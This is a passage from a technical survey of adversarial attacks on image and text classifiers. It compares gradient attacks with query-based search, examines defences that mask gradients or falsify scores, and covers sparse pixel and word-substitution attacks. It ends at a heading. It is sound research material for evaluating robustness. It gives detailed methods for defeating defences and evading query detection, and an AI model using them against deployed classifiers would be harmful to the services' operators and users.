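PixelDefend tries to remove adversarial changes by using an image-generating network to make the picture more typical of the network's training data. This takes many network evaluations in a row, and backpropagation has to go through all of them. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gradient of 1 becomes zero after about 150 evaluations if each one halves it, and too large to store after 128 if each one doubles it.

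The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole defense because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided the long backward pass with BPDA. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.031, compared with the 46% the paper had claimed.

Another fix is to search over different variables. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the defence $g$ does not change its outputs, meaning $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The model's output is then $f(h(z))$, and its gradient with respect to $z$ no longer passes through the defence's long computation.

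Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the nearest one that its image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, so the defence would fail even if it always found the nearest one. In practice, Defense-GAN finds the nearest picture only approximately, and its errors disrupted this attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke only partially.

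### Jagged loss surfaces

A gradient can also be accurate at one point but misleading a short distance away. In the earlier example, the small ripples hardly changed the margin but largely determined its slope.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simple kind of classifier. A kernel machine labels a picture by measuring its similarity to the training pictures. The random-feature classifier, an approximation that needs less computation, adds up many waves with random frequencies. A wave's slope grows with its frequency but its height does not, so a few very fast waves can dominate the gradient. The Laplacian version draws its frequencies from a distribution that produces many extreme values.

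The table gives the robust accuracy of a Laplacian random-feature classifier against PGD and SPSA on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. SPSA estimates the gradient from score differences.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

SPSA was much stronger than PGD, although it used only 16 random directions per step. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the extreme frequencies. PGD was the stronger attack on Gaussian random-feature classifiers, which have fewer extreme frequencies.

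PGD also beat SPSA on the exact kernel machines, and Yadav and colleagues take this to confirm that these models do not mask their gradients. This is weak evidence, because SPSA estimated the gradient over 784 pixels from only 16 directions. On a linear model, such an estimate has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient. All their attacks on images also used cross-entropy, the loss that failed on the ballot classifiers.

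Adversarial training with single-step attacks can also produce a jagged loss surface. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted the loss along the gradient's direction for networks trained on CIFAR-10. On an undefended network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply near the original image and then fell, so a full FGSM step went past the peak.

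A network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255 correctly classified 71% of unaltered images, but 88.5% of images altered by an FGSM attack with the same budget. PGD, a gradient attack with shorter steps, was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0%. SPSA reduced it to 1%, so it had no advantage over PGD.

### The defences tested with SPSA in 2018

Uesato and colleagues showed early on that SPSA could expose defences whose gradients were unusable. They compared accuracy under attacks like those in the original papers with accuracy under attacks on the complete model.

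| Defence and images | Earlier attack | Accuracy | Attack on the complete model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | PGD on the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | FGSM on the undefended network | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| Denoising network, ImageNet | Transfer from the undefended network | 75% | PGD | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Attack on 21 fixed variations | 36% | Averaged gradients | 1% |

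The ImageNet attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 and the CIFAR-10 attack had 8/255. The earlier attacks on JPEG and PixelDefend took their gradients from the undefended network and relied on the result transferring to the defended one, so these comparisons do not show SPSA beating PGD on the same model. With the denoising network, which was fully differentiable, accuracy fell from 75% to 0% once PGD included the defense in its gradient calculation.

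SPSA and BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10% and 9%, but the tests used different versions of the defence, and Uesato and colleagues had enough compute to test only 100 images. SPSA needed no differentiable stand-in, but it used many more model runs. Their settings allowed 100 steps with 8,192 directions each, or about 1.6 million queries if each direction takes two, although many attacks finished within ten steps.

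### Square Attack on masked networks

The Square Attack paper compares search and PGD on the same MNIST network, which was adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The attacks had an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, and those without gradients could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 69.2% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 51.3% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 36.0% |
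| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandit attack | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

One run of Square Attack was far stronger than 100 runs of PGD. This may be because adversarial training taught the network to treat each pixel as nearly black or nearly white. Small changes would then have almost no effect, so the gradient would be close to zero, but larger changes to a few pixels would still affect the output.

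This would also explain why some of the gradient-free attacks did badly. SignHunter changes all 784 pixels by the same amount, which an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5 limits to about 0.09 each. SimBA used larger steps of 0.5, but it tries one pixel at a time and keeps only changes that help on their own. The budget also limited it to 25 such changes. Square Attack can change a whole 5-by-5 window by 0.5 per pixel in one query, and can later move that part of the budget elsewhere.

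With enough restarts, PGD can sometimes match search. Logit squeezing is a training method that penalises large logits. On an MNIST network trained this way, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, one PGD run left 70.6% accuracy and 10,000 restarts left 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack, with at most 20,000 queries, left 2.6%. But on a CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method, PGD with 100 restarts was stronger, leaving 1.7% accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack. Search helps most when the attacker does not know what is wrong with the gradient and restarts take a lot of compute.

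### Compression as a defence

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. Most of the compressors were neural networks and so had gradients, but these were not always useful. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 10 attack steps.

| Attack | Hyperprior | HiFiC | CRDR, high realism |
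|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 27.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| PGD through the compressor | 78.7% | 6.7% | 23.9% |
| BPDA, compressor treated as doing nothing | 3.2% | 32.2% | 50.8% |
| BPDA, trained stand-in | 0.02% | 8.0% | 26.6% |

Against Hyperprior, PGD with the exact gradient had no effect, and ignoring the compressor worked much better. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise left accuracy about the same, so the gradient contained almost no useful information. Using a second network trained to imitate the compressor reduced accuracy almost to zero.

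The best method depended on the compressor. HiFiC and CRDR at high realism add plausible details to make the reconstructed picture look natural. For both, the true gradient worked better than either stand-in at this budget. Treating the compressor as if it did nothing was a particularly poor approximation, probably because these compressors change the picture more.

Räber and colleagues argue that the protection from realistic compressors is genuine rather than a result of gradient masking. The loss surface of CRDR, a compressor with adjustable realism, was no rougher at high realism than at low. But at both settings it varied about six times as much as the classifier's own loss surface, so some masking may be present in both.

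The 10-step attack was also too short. On a smaller set of images, accuracy at high realism fell from 24.4% after 10 steps to 6.5% after 400, dropping by a point even between steps 200 and 400. At low realism, accuracy after 400 steps was 1.5%, so realism does seem to make attacks somewhat harder.

They also argue that the protection at smaller budgets is genuine because accuracy falls nearly to zero at larger ones. However, a larger budget can also compensate for a poor gradient. On the toy classifier, an attacker with a large enough budget could succeed with only slightly more than half of the signs correct. Their main comparison does not include a score-based search through the whole model, which would be a useful further test.

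### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking. The most direct is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Someone with the model's weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack, so the strongest white-box attack should be at least as good. If search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the PGD result overstates the model's robustness.

This sign had already appeared in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

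The other four signs also come from comparing attacks that should have a predictable order:

- A single gradient step beats many steps. The longer attack is probably getting stuck near the starting picture.
- A larger budget does not help. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, yet cross-entropy APGD reduced one ballot classifier to 0% accuracy at 64/255 and left 45.3% at 255/255.
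- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. An attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one from another category.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

A defence can mask gradients without showing these signs, because the comparison attack may also be weak. Gomes tested a CIFAR-10 defence called Adversarial Interpolation with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 73.5% under PGD and 73.0% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, so comparing the two gave almost no sign of masking. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%. SPSA used 256 samples per step for 15 steps, which may have been too few.

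Other signs did give a warning. Doubling the budget reduced accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and accuracy was still 4.0% when PGD had no budget limit. The sample was apparently small, since Gomes's percentages all fall on whole or half points, but the gap of more than 30 points between PGD and AutoAttack is too large for a small sample to explain.

Gomes also objects that a checklist gives only yes-or-no answers, but masking varies in degree. The network trained on FGSM examples masked its gradient well enough to defeat FGSM but not PGD, while Hyperprior's gradient was useless even to PGD with 400 steps.

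### Why AutoAttack combines gradients and search

AutoAttack, the ensemble by Croce and Hein, has four parts: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack. The first three use gradients but can fail for different reasons. Unlike APGD, the boundary attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can still work when the gradients are bad for all three.

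An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack on it. If two attacks each fool the model on 50 of 100 images, with 20 in common, together they fool it on 80. Using only one of them would miss 30 of those failures. Search can therefore improve the evaluation even when it is weaker than the gradient attacks overall. On all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack, a random search method, was the strongest attack in the ensemble.

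AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, was run on more than 50 defended models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than in the original evaluation in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses in a particular defence. Talluri describes a later gradient attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It was designed for losses with several terms, where the gradient of one term can overwhelm the others and push the attack in a poor direction. Talluri also reports that defences which clean images with diffusion models, a type of image generator, collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend designing an attack for each defence after its developers have finished it, and a new one if they change the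 defence.

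## Where search falls short and the gradient succeeds

Search beat PGD in those tests because something had gone wrong with the gradient. When the gradient works, PGD usually fools the model on more images than search does and needs far less computation.

### Search and PGD on adversarially trained networks

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA with PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They did not expect gradient masking, but they wanted to check whether training had made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, so running both attacks would have lowered the measured accuracy to about 46.8%.

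The two attacks therefore seem to find mostly the same weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues see this as further evidence, though far from conclusive, that PGD is close to the best possible attack on differentiable image classifiers. However, some of the agreement was guaranteed, because images the network got wrong before any attack count against it under both methods. SPSA also follows an estimate of the gradient that PGD computes exactly, so the two would probably find similar adversarial examples. Square Attack is a more independent check because it makes large jumps and never estimates a gradient.

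Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran that check as part of AutoAttack. Their A3 module rescales a network's internal signals to weaken the ones that adversarial changes exploit. On a ResNet-18 with A3 and adversarial training, Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four parts. They take this as a sign that A3 does not mask gradients, but their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8/255, leave some doubt.

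| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.5% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| ResNet-18 with A3 | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points of accuracy under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack. PGD therefore misses far more adversarial examples on the network with A3 than on the one without it, even though better gradient attacks find them. Square Attack's weakness shows that search had no advantage over those attacks, but it doesn't show that plain PGD was enough.

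The most robust CIFAR-10 models now do much better than this. RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. As of June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues as first, with about 74% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Two large networks from 2020 and 2021, which Talluri includes in a March 2026 snapshot of the ranking, keep about 66%.

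### What makes search expensive

Uesato and colleagues point out that adversarial training would be impractical with attacks like SPSA, which are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks. The size of this gap depends partly on the number of pixels and the curvature of the loss, but also on the attacker's goal and what the service returns.

Search attacks need especially many queries to produce a particular label. On Inception v3, a random target multiplied Square Attack's median number of queries by 119 and its average by 23. The median probably rose more because an untargeted attack often succeeds early, when one of the first random patterns pushes the picture into some neighbouring category. Those patterns will almost never produce one label chosen at random from a thousand. SimBA doesn't have this early success, and a target made it only seven to eight times slower. For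 an attacker with the weights, a gradient step takes the same computation with or without a target, although a targeted attack may need more steps.

A tight perturbation budget also hampers search more than it hampers gradient-based attacks. On the toy classifier, an attacker must get five sixths of the signs right with a budget of 0.03, but only two thirds with a budget of 0.06. An attacker who estimates the gradient and takes one step needs about 9,400 random directions at 0.03 and 1,900 at 0.06, while an attacker with the weights needs only one gradient at either budget.

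*Random Logit Scaling* reports average query counts for untargeted attacks on undefended networks at two $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Nearly all of the attacks succeeded, so the averages are comparable.

| Network and images | Square Attack, 0.05 | Square Attack, 0.1 | Bandit attack, 0.05 | Bandit attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 115 | 20 | 213 | 62 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 261 | 38 | 338 | 86 |
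| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74 | 20 | 428 | 207 |

Halving the budget from 0.1 to 0.05 made Square Attack 3.6 to 7 times slower.

Rounding can hide the effect of a small step. Suppose the toy classifier has two categories and reports the target's probability, initially 0.119, to two decimal places. Changing one pixel by 0.03 moves this probability by only 0.00003, so moving it by 0.01 takes about 300 pixel changes in the right direction. Almost any single step would leave the reported score unchanged, and SimBA would reject it. If the service returns no scores, the attacker has to use a label-only method, which usually needs many more queries.

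When queries are limited, a search attack fails on images that need more queries than the limit allows. *Dashed Line Defense* tested Square Attack with a limit of 2,500 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attack fooled an undefended WideResNet-50 on 98.4% of images but MaxViT-T, a more robust network, on only 84.9%.

### Noisy and reversed answers

A service can make search harder by adding random noise to every picture before classifying it, so that the score changes even when the attacker sends the same picture twice. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests on ResNet-18, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 79.0%, but it also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. With a standard deviation of 0.01, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but the attack still succeeded 89.8% of the time.

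The published objection to random defences is that an attacker can average the noise away. When the attacker sent 25 copies of each picture and averaged the scores, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time against noise of 0.01.

Other defences leave the picture alone and change the scores afterwards, keeping the top label the same so that ordinary accuracy doesn't fall. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, divides the true category's lead over its nearest competitor into intervals. Its simplest version reverses the slope within each interval, so the reported lead grows as the actual lead shrinks. This sends ordinary search the wrong way, but an attacker who knows about the reversal can search in the opposite direction. On RegNet-Y, another ImageNet network, accuracy was 79.9% under the ordinary Square Attack and 17.5% under an attack that allowed for reversals.

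A second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches so that neither direction works throughout. *Dashed Line Defense* and *Random Logit Scaling* both describe attackers who switch direction whenever they stop making progress. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests, switching direction raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

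### Dashed Line Defense

Dashed Line Defense (DLD) tries to mislead the attacker in both directions. It also divides the lead, measured in raw scores, into intervals, but it cuts each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. If $r$ is the distance of the true lead above the bottom of its interval and $\tau$ is the interval's length, the reported distance is

$$h\tau + (1-h)\,r \quad\text{or}\quad h\tau - h\,r,$$

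depending on the strip. The first rule rises with the true lead and the second falls. The tests used $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, with strips 0.12 wide.

Suppose the true category leads by 4.9, which DLD returns as 5.23. The attacker finds a change that reduces the true lead to 4.7. That value falls in a strip where the other rule applies, so the returned lead drops to 0.39 and the attacker keeps the change. A further change that reduces the true lead to 4.0 would bring the attack closer to success, but DLD returns 0.60, so the attacker rejects it. Every smaller lead in the interval also looks worse than 0.39. The attacker can escape only with a single change that moves the true lead out of the interval, which here means below zero, where the attack has already succeeded.

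The developers prove a bound for a version that chooses between the rules at random. If the first rule has probability $p$ and one step can change the lead by at most $c$, an ordinary search with unlimited queries succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau-c)/c \rfloor}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\tau = 6$ and $c = 0.5$, this is about 1 in 2,000. The proof assumes the true category starts with a lead of at least $\tau$. In the experiments, the ordinary Square Attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of images for WideResNet-50. Presumably some images started with a smaller lead, or some of the attack's steps changed the scores by much more than 0.5.

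The table gives WideResNet-50's accuracy under four versions of Square Attack, each with 2,500 queries. Two of them sometimes accept a change that looks worse, one at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that falls over time (simulated annealing).

| Attacker's method | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
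| Accepting some worse changes | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. But simulated annealing is a weak attack even on the undefended network, where it leaves 58.1% accuracy, so DLD adds only 2.8 points against it. An attack that handled false scores without losing so much strength would probably lower DLD's accuracy further. The 60.9% is therefore an upper bound on DLD's true worst-case accuracy, and perhaps a loose one.

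### Random logit scaling

Random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number for each query. The categories keep their order, but the gaps between their probabilities vary widely.

For the picture with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for dog, a multiplier of 0.5 puts cat's reported probability 0.20 above fox's. The attacker then finds a change that raises the fox logit to 1.5, which is real progress. If the next multiplier is 5, the reported gap grows to 0.85, and the attacker rejects the change.

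The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

| Network and multipliers | NES | Bandit attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50, no defence | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% |
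| ResNet-50, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

When Square Attack succeeded against the widest range of multipliers, it usually did so almost at once. On ResNet-50, its successful attacks took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. False scores stop the search from improving a picture, but sometimes Square Attack's starting stripes or one of its first squares is enough to fool the model. This happens more often with a larger budget. Raising the budget to 0.1 increased the success rate on ResNet-50 from 48.5% to 86.9%.

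Giving the attacker more queries made little difference. In one test with the widest range, the success rate rose only from 44.5% with 1,000 queries to 46.2% with 10,000. The developers conclude that the defence makes the model more robust and does not merely delay the attack. However, this attacker treated every answer as accurate. When the attacker averaged 100 answers for each picture, the success rate on ResNet-18 was 73.2%. The developers acknowledge that enough repeated answers could cancel out the randomness, but argue that so many repeats would be expensive and easier to notice.

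### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, which shares an author with *Random Logit Scaling*, instead proposes a defense without randomness. The same picture always gets the same answer, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker.

For each query, the defence uses backpropagation to compute how the classifier's logits respond to the pixels. It then searches for altered probabilities that turn the slope the attacker sees as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label the same and the total change in the probabilities within 0.5. This adds about 15% to the time per query.

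These are the success rates for untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries:

| Defence | Square Attack | Bandit attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 80.5% | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 25.1% | 21.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 28.1% | 14.5% |

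Gradient confusion defended best against two of the three attacks. But on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images defended by gradient confusion and 26.7% of those defended by AAA-sine.

It is not clear how much of the protection comes from misdirection. Over 100 rounds of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 images, the angle between the visible slope and the true one averaged about 27°. An attacker who followed the visible slope would still make 89% of the best possible progress per small step. Hill climbing with small random steps would misjudge only about 15% of them, since a random direction is uphill on one slope and downhill on the other with probability $\theta/180°$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the slopes. This much misdirection seems too little to explain a fall in the success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ImageNet images the angles were often larger,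 around 50°.

The developers also tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16, one that averages repeated answers and one that switches direction. The better of the two succeeded on 40.5% of images against AAA-sine, 36.2% against random logit scaling and 30.1% against gradient confusion. The ordinary attack did better against gradient confusion, succeeding on 33.8% of images, so neither adaptive version was well suited to that defence, and the worst-case success rate against it is at least 33.8%.

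Honest users also receive the altered scores. On 1,000 ImageNet images, gradient confusion changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise. The 0.58 average is above the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities afterwards. Altered scores could matter for medical software that passes uncertain cases to a doctor, because the reported confidence may no longer show which cases are uncertain.

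### Looking for the search itself

A service can also look for attacks by comparing each query with earlier ones. Someone running SimBA may send thousands of pictures that differ from one another by only a few pixels, which few ordinary users would do. *Dashed Line Defense* notes that this kind of detection in effect limits the number of queries, so attackers have to use them more carefully. It could work well alongside random answers, because an attacker has to send many copies of the same picture to average out the randomness. But consecutive frames of a video also look nearly identical, so a strict detector could block legitimate users.

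### An attacker who has the weights

Random scaling, DLD and gradient confusion all return the same top label as the undefended network for every picture. An attacker who has the weights can therefore run PGD on the undefended classifier and submit only the finished picture. The defence may report a misleading confidence, but the label is still wrong, so the network's robust accuracy against this attacker is the same as it was without the defence. On the toy classifier, for example, FGSM raises the target's margin to +1, and multiplying the scores by any positive number keeps that margin positive.

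Detecting similar queries does not help either, because the attacker does all the intermediate steps on another computer. Adding noise to the input helps somewhat, since the finished picture has to fool the classifier after the service has added the noise. The attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture, as Athalye and colleagues did for random resizing.

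An attacker without the weights can also avoid the altered scores by using a label-only attack or by transferring examples from a substitute model. Random scaling and DLD offer no protection against label-only attacks, according to the papers that introduced these defences.

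## Attacks limited to a few pixels or to whole words

Having the model's weights helps less when the attacker cannot rely on small changes. Under an $\ell_0$ budget, the attacker may change only a few pixels but can give each any colour, so each change has to be large to have much effect. In a text, the attacker has to replace whole words. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but the attacker needs to know the effect of a large one and also has to choose which pixels or words to change.

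### Large changes to single pixels

Suppose an attacker may brighten one of two pixels by any amount $s$ up to 1. Brightening the first changes the target's margin by $2s - 3s^2$, and brightening the second changes it by $0.5s$. At $s = 0.03$, the first pixel adds 0.057 and the second adds 0.015, so choosing the pixel with the larger gradient works for small changes. But the first pixel can add at most about 0.33, and brightening it fully lowers the margin by 1. The second adds 0.5 at full strength, so it is the better choice here even though its starting slope is only a quarter as steep.

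*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a limit for this kind of error. If a pixel changes by $v$, its slopes are $g$, and $\lambda$ limits how fast those slopes can change, then the true change in the margin satisfies

$$|\Delta m - g \cdot v| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|v\|_2^2.$$

The possible error grows with the square of the step, while the predicted gain grows only in proportion to it. For the first pixel, $\lambda$ is 6, so the prediction for a full change can be wrong by up to 3. The actual error is 3, because the gradient's predicted gain is 2 but the margin falls by 1.

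### Sparse-RS

Search attacks on a few pixels began with very simple methods. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) changed one randomly chosen pixel. They found that a few tries were often enough to cause a misclassification on small images, although the new pixel value could lie outside the valid range. Larger images required changing about 50 pixels. Su, Vargas and Sakurai used evolutionary search instead, in what is now known as the one-pixel attack.

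Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, adapted the random search of Square Attack to this setting. With a budget of $k$ pixels, the attack works as follows:

1. Pick $k$ pixels at random and set each of their colour channels to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and pick the same number of new ones.
3. Give the new pixels random colours in the same way and query the model.
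4. Keep the new picture if the margin has improved, and otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as it goes on. Every image it tries is within the pixel budget, so it needs no projection. The gradient attack PGD<sub>0</sub>, by contrast, changes many pixels and then has to undo most of the changes.

Croce and colleagues tested both on 500 ImageNet photographs, allowing changes to 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

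| Attack | What the attacker sees | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD<sub>0</sub> | Weights | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| PGD<sub>0</sub> with estimated gradients | Scores | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 1.8% | 4.2% |

The score-based attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image, but Sparse-RS often needed far fewer. When allowed to change 150 pixels on VGG-16, it succeeded on every image with a median of 25 queries.

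Croce and colleagues also calculate how many queries the search needs on a linear classifier with black-or-white pixels. The attacker needs only $k$ good pixels, not the best $k$. By their formula, finding 50 pixels that all rank among the best 5,000 of 50,176 takes about 2,300 queries on average, while measuring every pixel's weight first would take about 50,000.

Sparse-RS led partly because PGD<sub>0</sub> was weak. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced a better gradient attack, sPGD, which gives every pixel a priority and changes only the $k$ pixels with the highest priorities. It uses gradients to update the priorities and the colours, and draws new priorities at random when it gets stuck. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared sPGD with Sparse-RS at 10,000 steps each. The table gives robust accuracy, using the better of two versions of sPGD.

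| Network and images | Pixels | sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| XCiT transformer with $\ell_\infty$ training, ImageNet | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18 with $\ell_2$ training, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-18 with $\ell_\infty$ training, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-18 trained against sPGD, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |

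Search therefore has no general advantage under an $\ell_0$ budget. It does best when the attacker may change very few pixels, because there are fewer combinations to search. It also needs many steps. *Sparse-PGD* reports that sPGD was far stronger than search on most networks when both attacks had fewer than 1,000 steps, although each sPGD step takes about three times the computation of a search query because it includes a backward pass.

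### Why search can win without gradient masking

*Sparse-PGD* describes Sparse-RS's successes as gradient masking and attributes them to the shape of the budget, because after projection the step can point in a very different direction from the gradient. But search can do better even when the gradient is correct. In the two-pixel example, both slopes are correct and an attack with a small $\ell_\infty$ budget could use them, but they do not predict the effect of a full change.

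*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a single pixel. It compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects of every possible one-pixel addition, found by running the model on each one partway through attacks. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On one robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would each reduce the true category's lead by 0.074 on average, but they increased it by 0.020. The predictions were least accurate for the pixels with the steepest slopes.

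On the networks trained against sPGD, the gradient even tended to rank helpful pixels below unhelpful ones. Gradient masking is a more plausible explanation for these networks, since their training could have produced gradients that mislead that particular attack.

The other difference is that sPGD accepts every new picture, even a worse one, while Sparse-RS keeps only improvements. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attacker who may change 20 pixels needs at least 10 helpful ones. If the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels help, an attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

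### Estimating the effect of a new word

A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a point a tenth of the way from the embedding of "good" to that of "decent" usually doesn't correspond to a word. Random search follows the gradient on average only if its steps are small enough for the gradient to stay nearly constant, and replacing a word is generally too large a step.

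Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient anyway, to rank the possible replacements. They write each position $i$ in the text as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, which is 1 for the item present and 0 for the rest. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in the loss $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

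One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every replacement at every position. Testing every replacement directly on a 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take about 200,000 queries. To make several changes, HotFlip computes new gradients after each change and keeps the most promising sequences of changes.

HotFlip fooled a news-topic classifier on 98% of texts by changing individual characters. Changing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the word it replaced. With one or two changes, they found only 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the film-review sentences that a classifier had labeled correctly.

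The estimate can also rank the replacements in the wrong order. Suppose a sentiment classifier is given "A good film with a warm ending" and its positive score is 1.2 higher than its negative score. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Replacement | Predicted change in the lead | True change | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| good → solid | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| good → decent | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
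| warm → gentle | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| warm → tender | −0.4 | +0.2 | 1.4 |

The gradient ranks "solid" first and predicts that it will change the label, but the classifier still labels the sentence positive. Only "decent" changes the label. The prediction for "solid" fails because the gradient at "good" reflects only the start of the path from "good" to "solid", where the positive label's lead falls steeply. The lead recovers later in the path.

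### TextFooler

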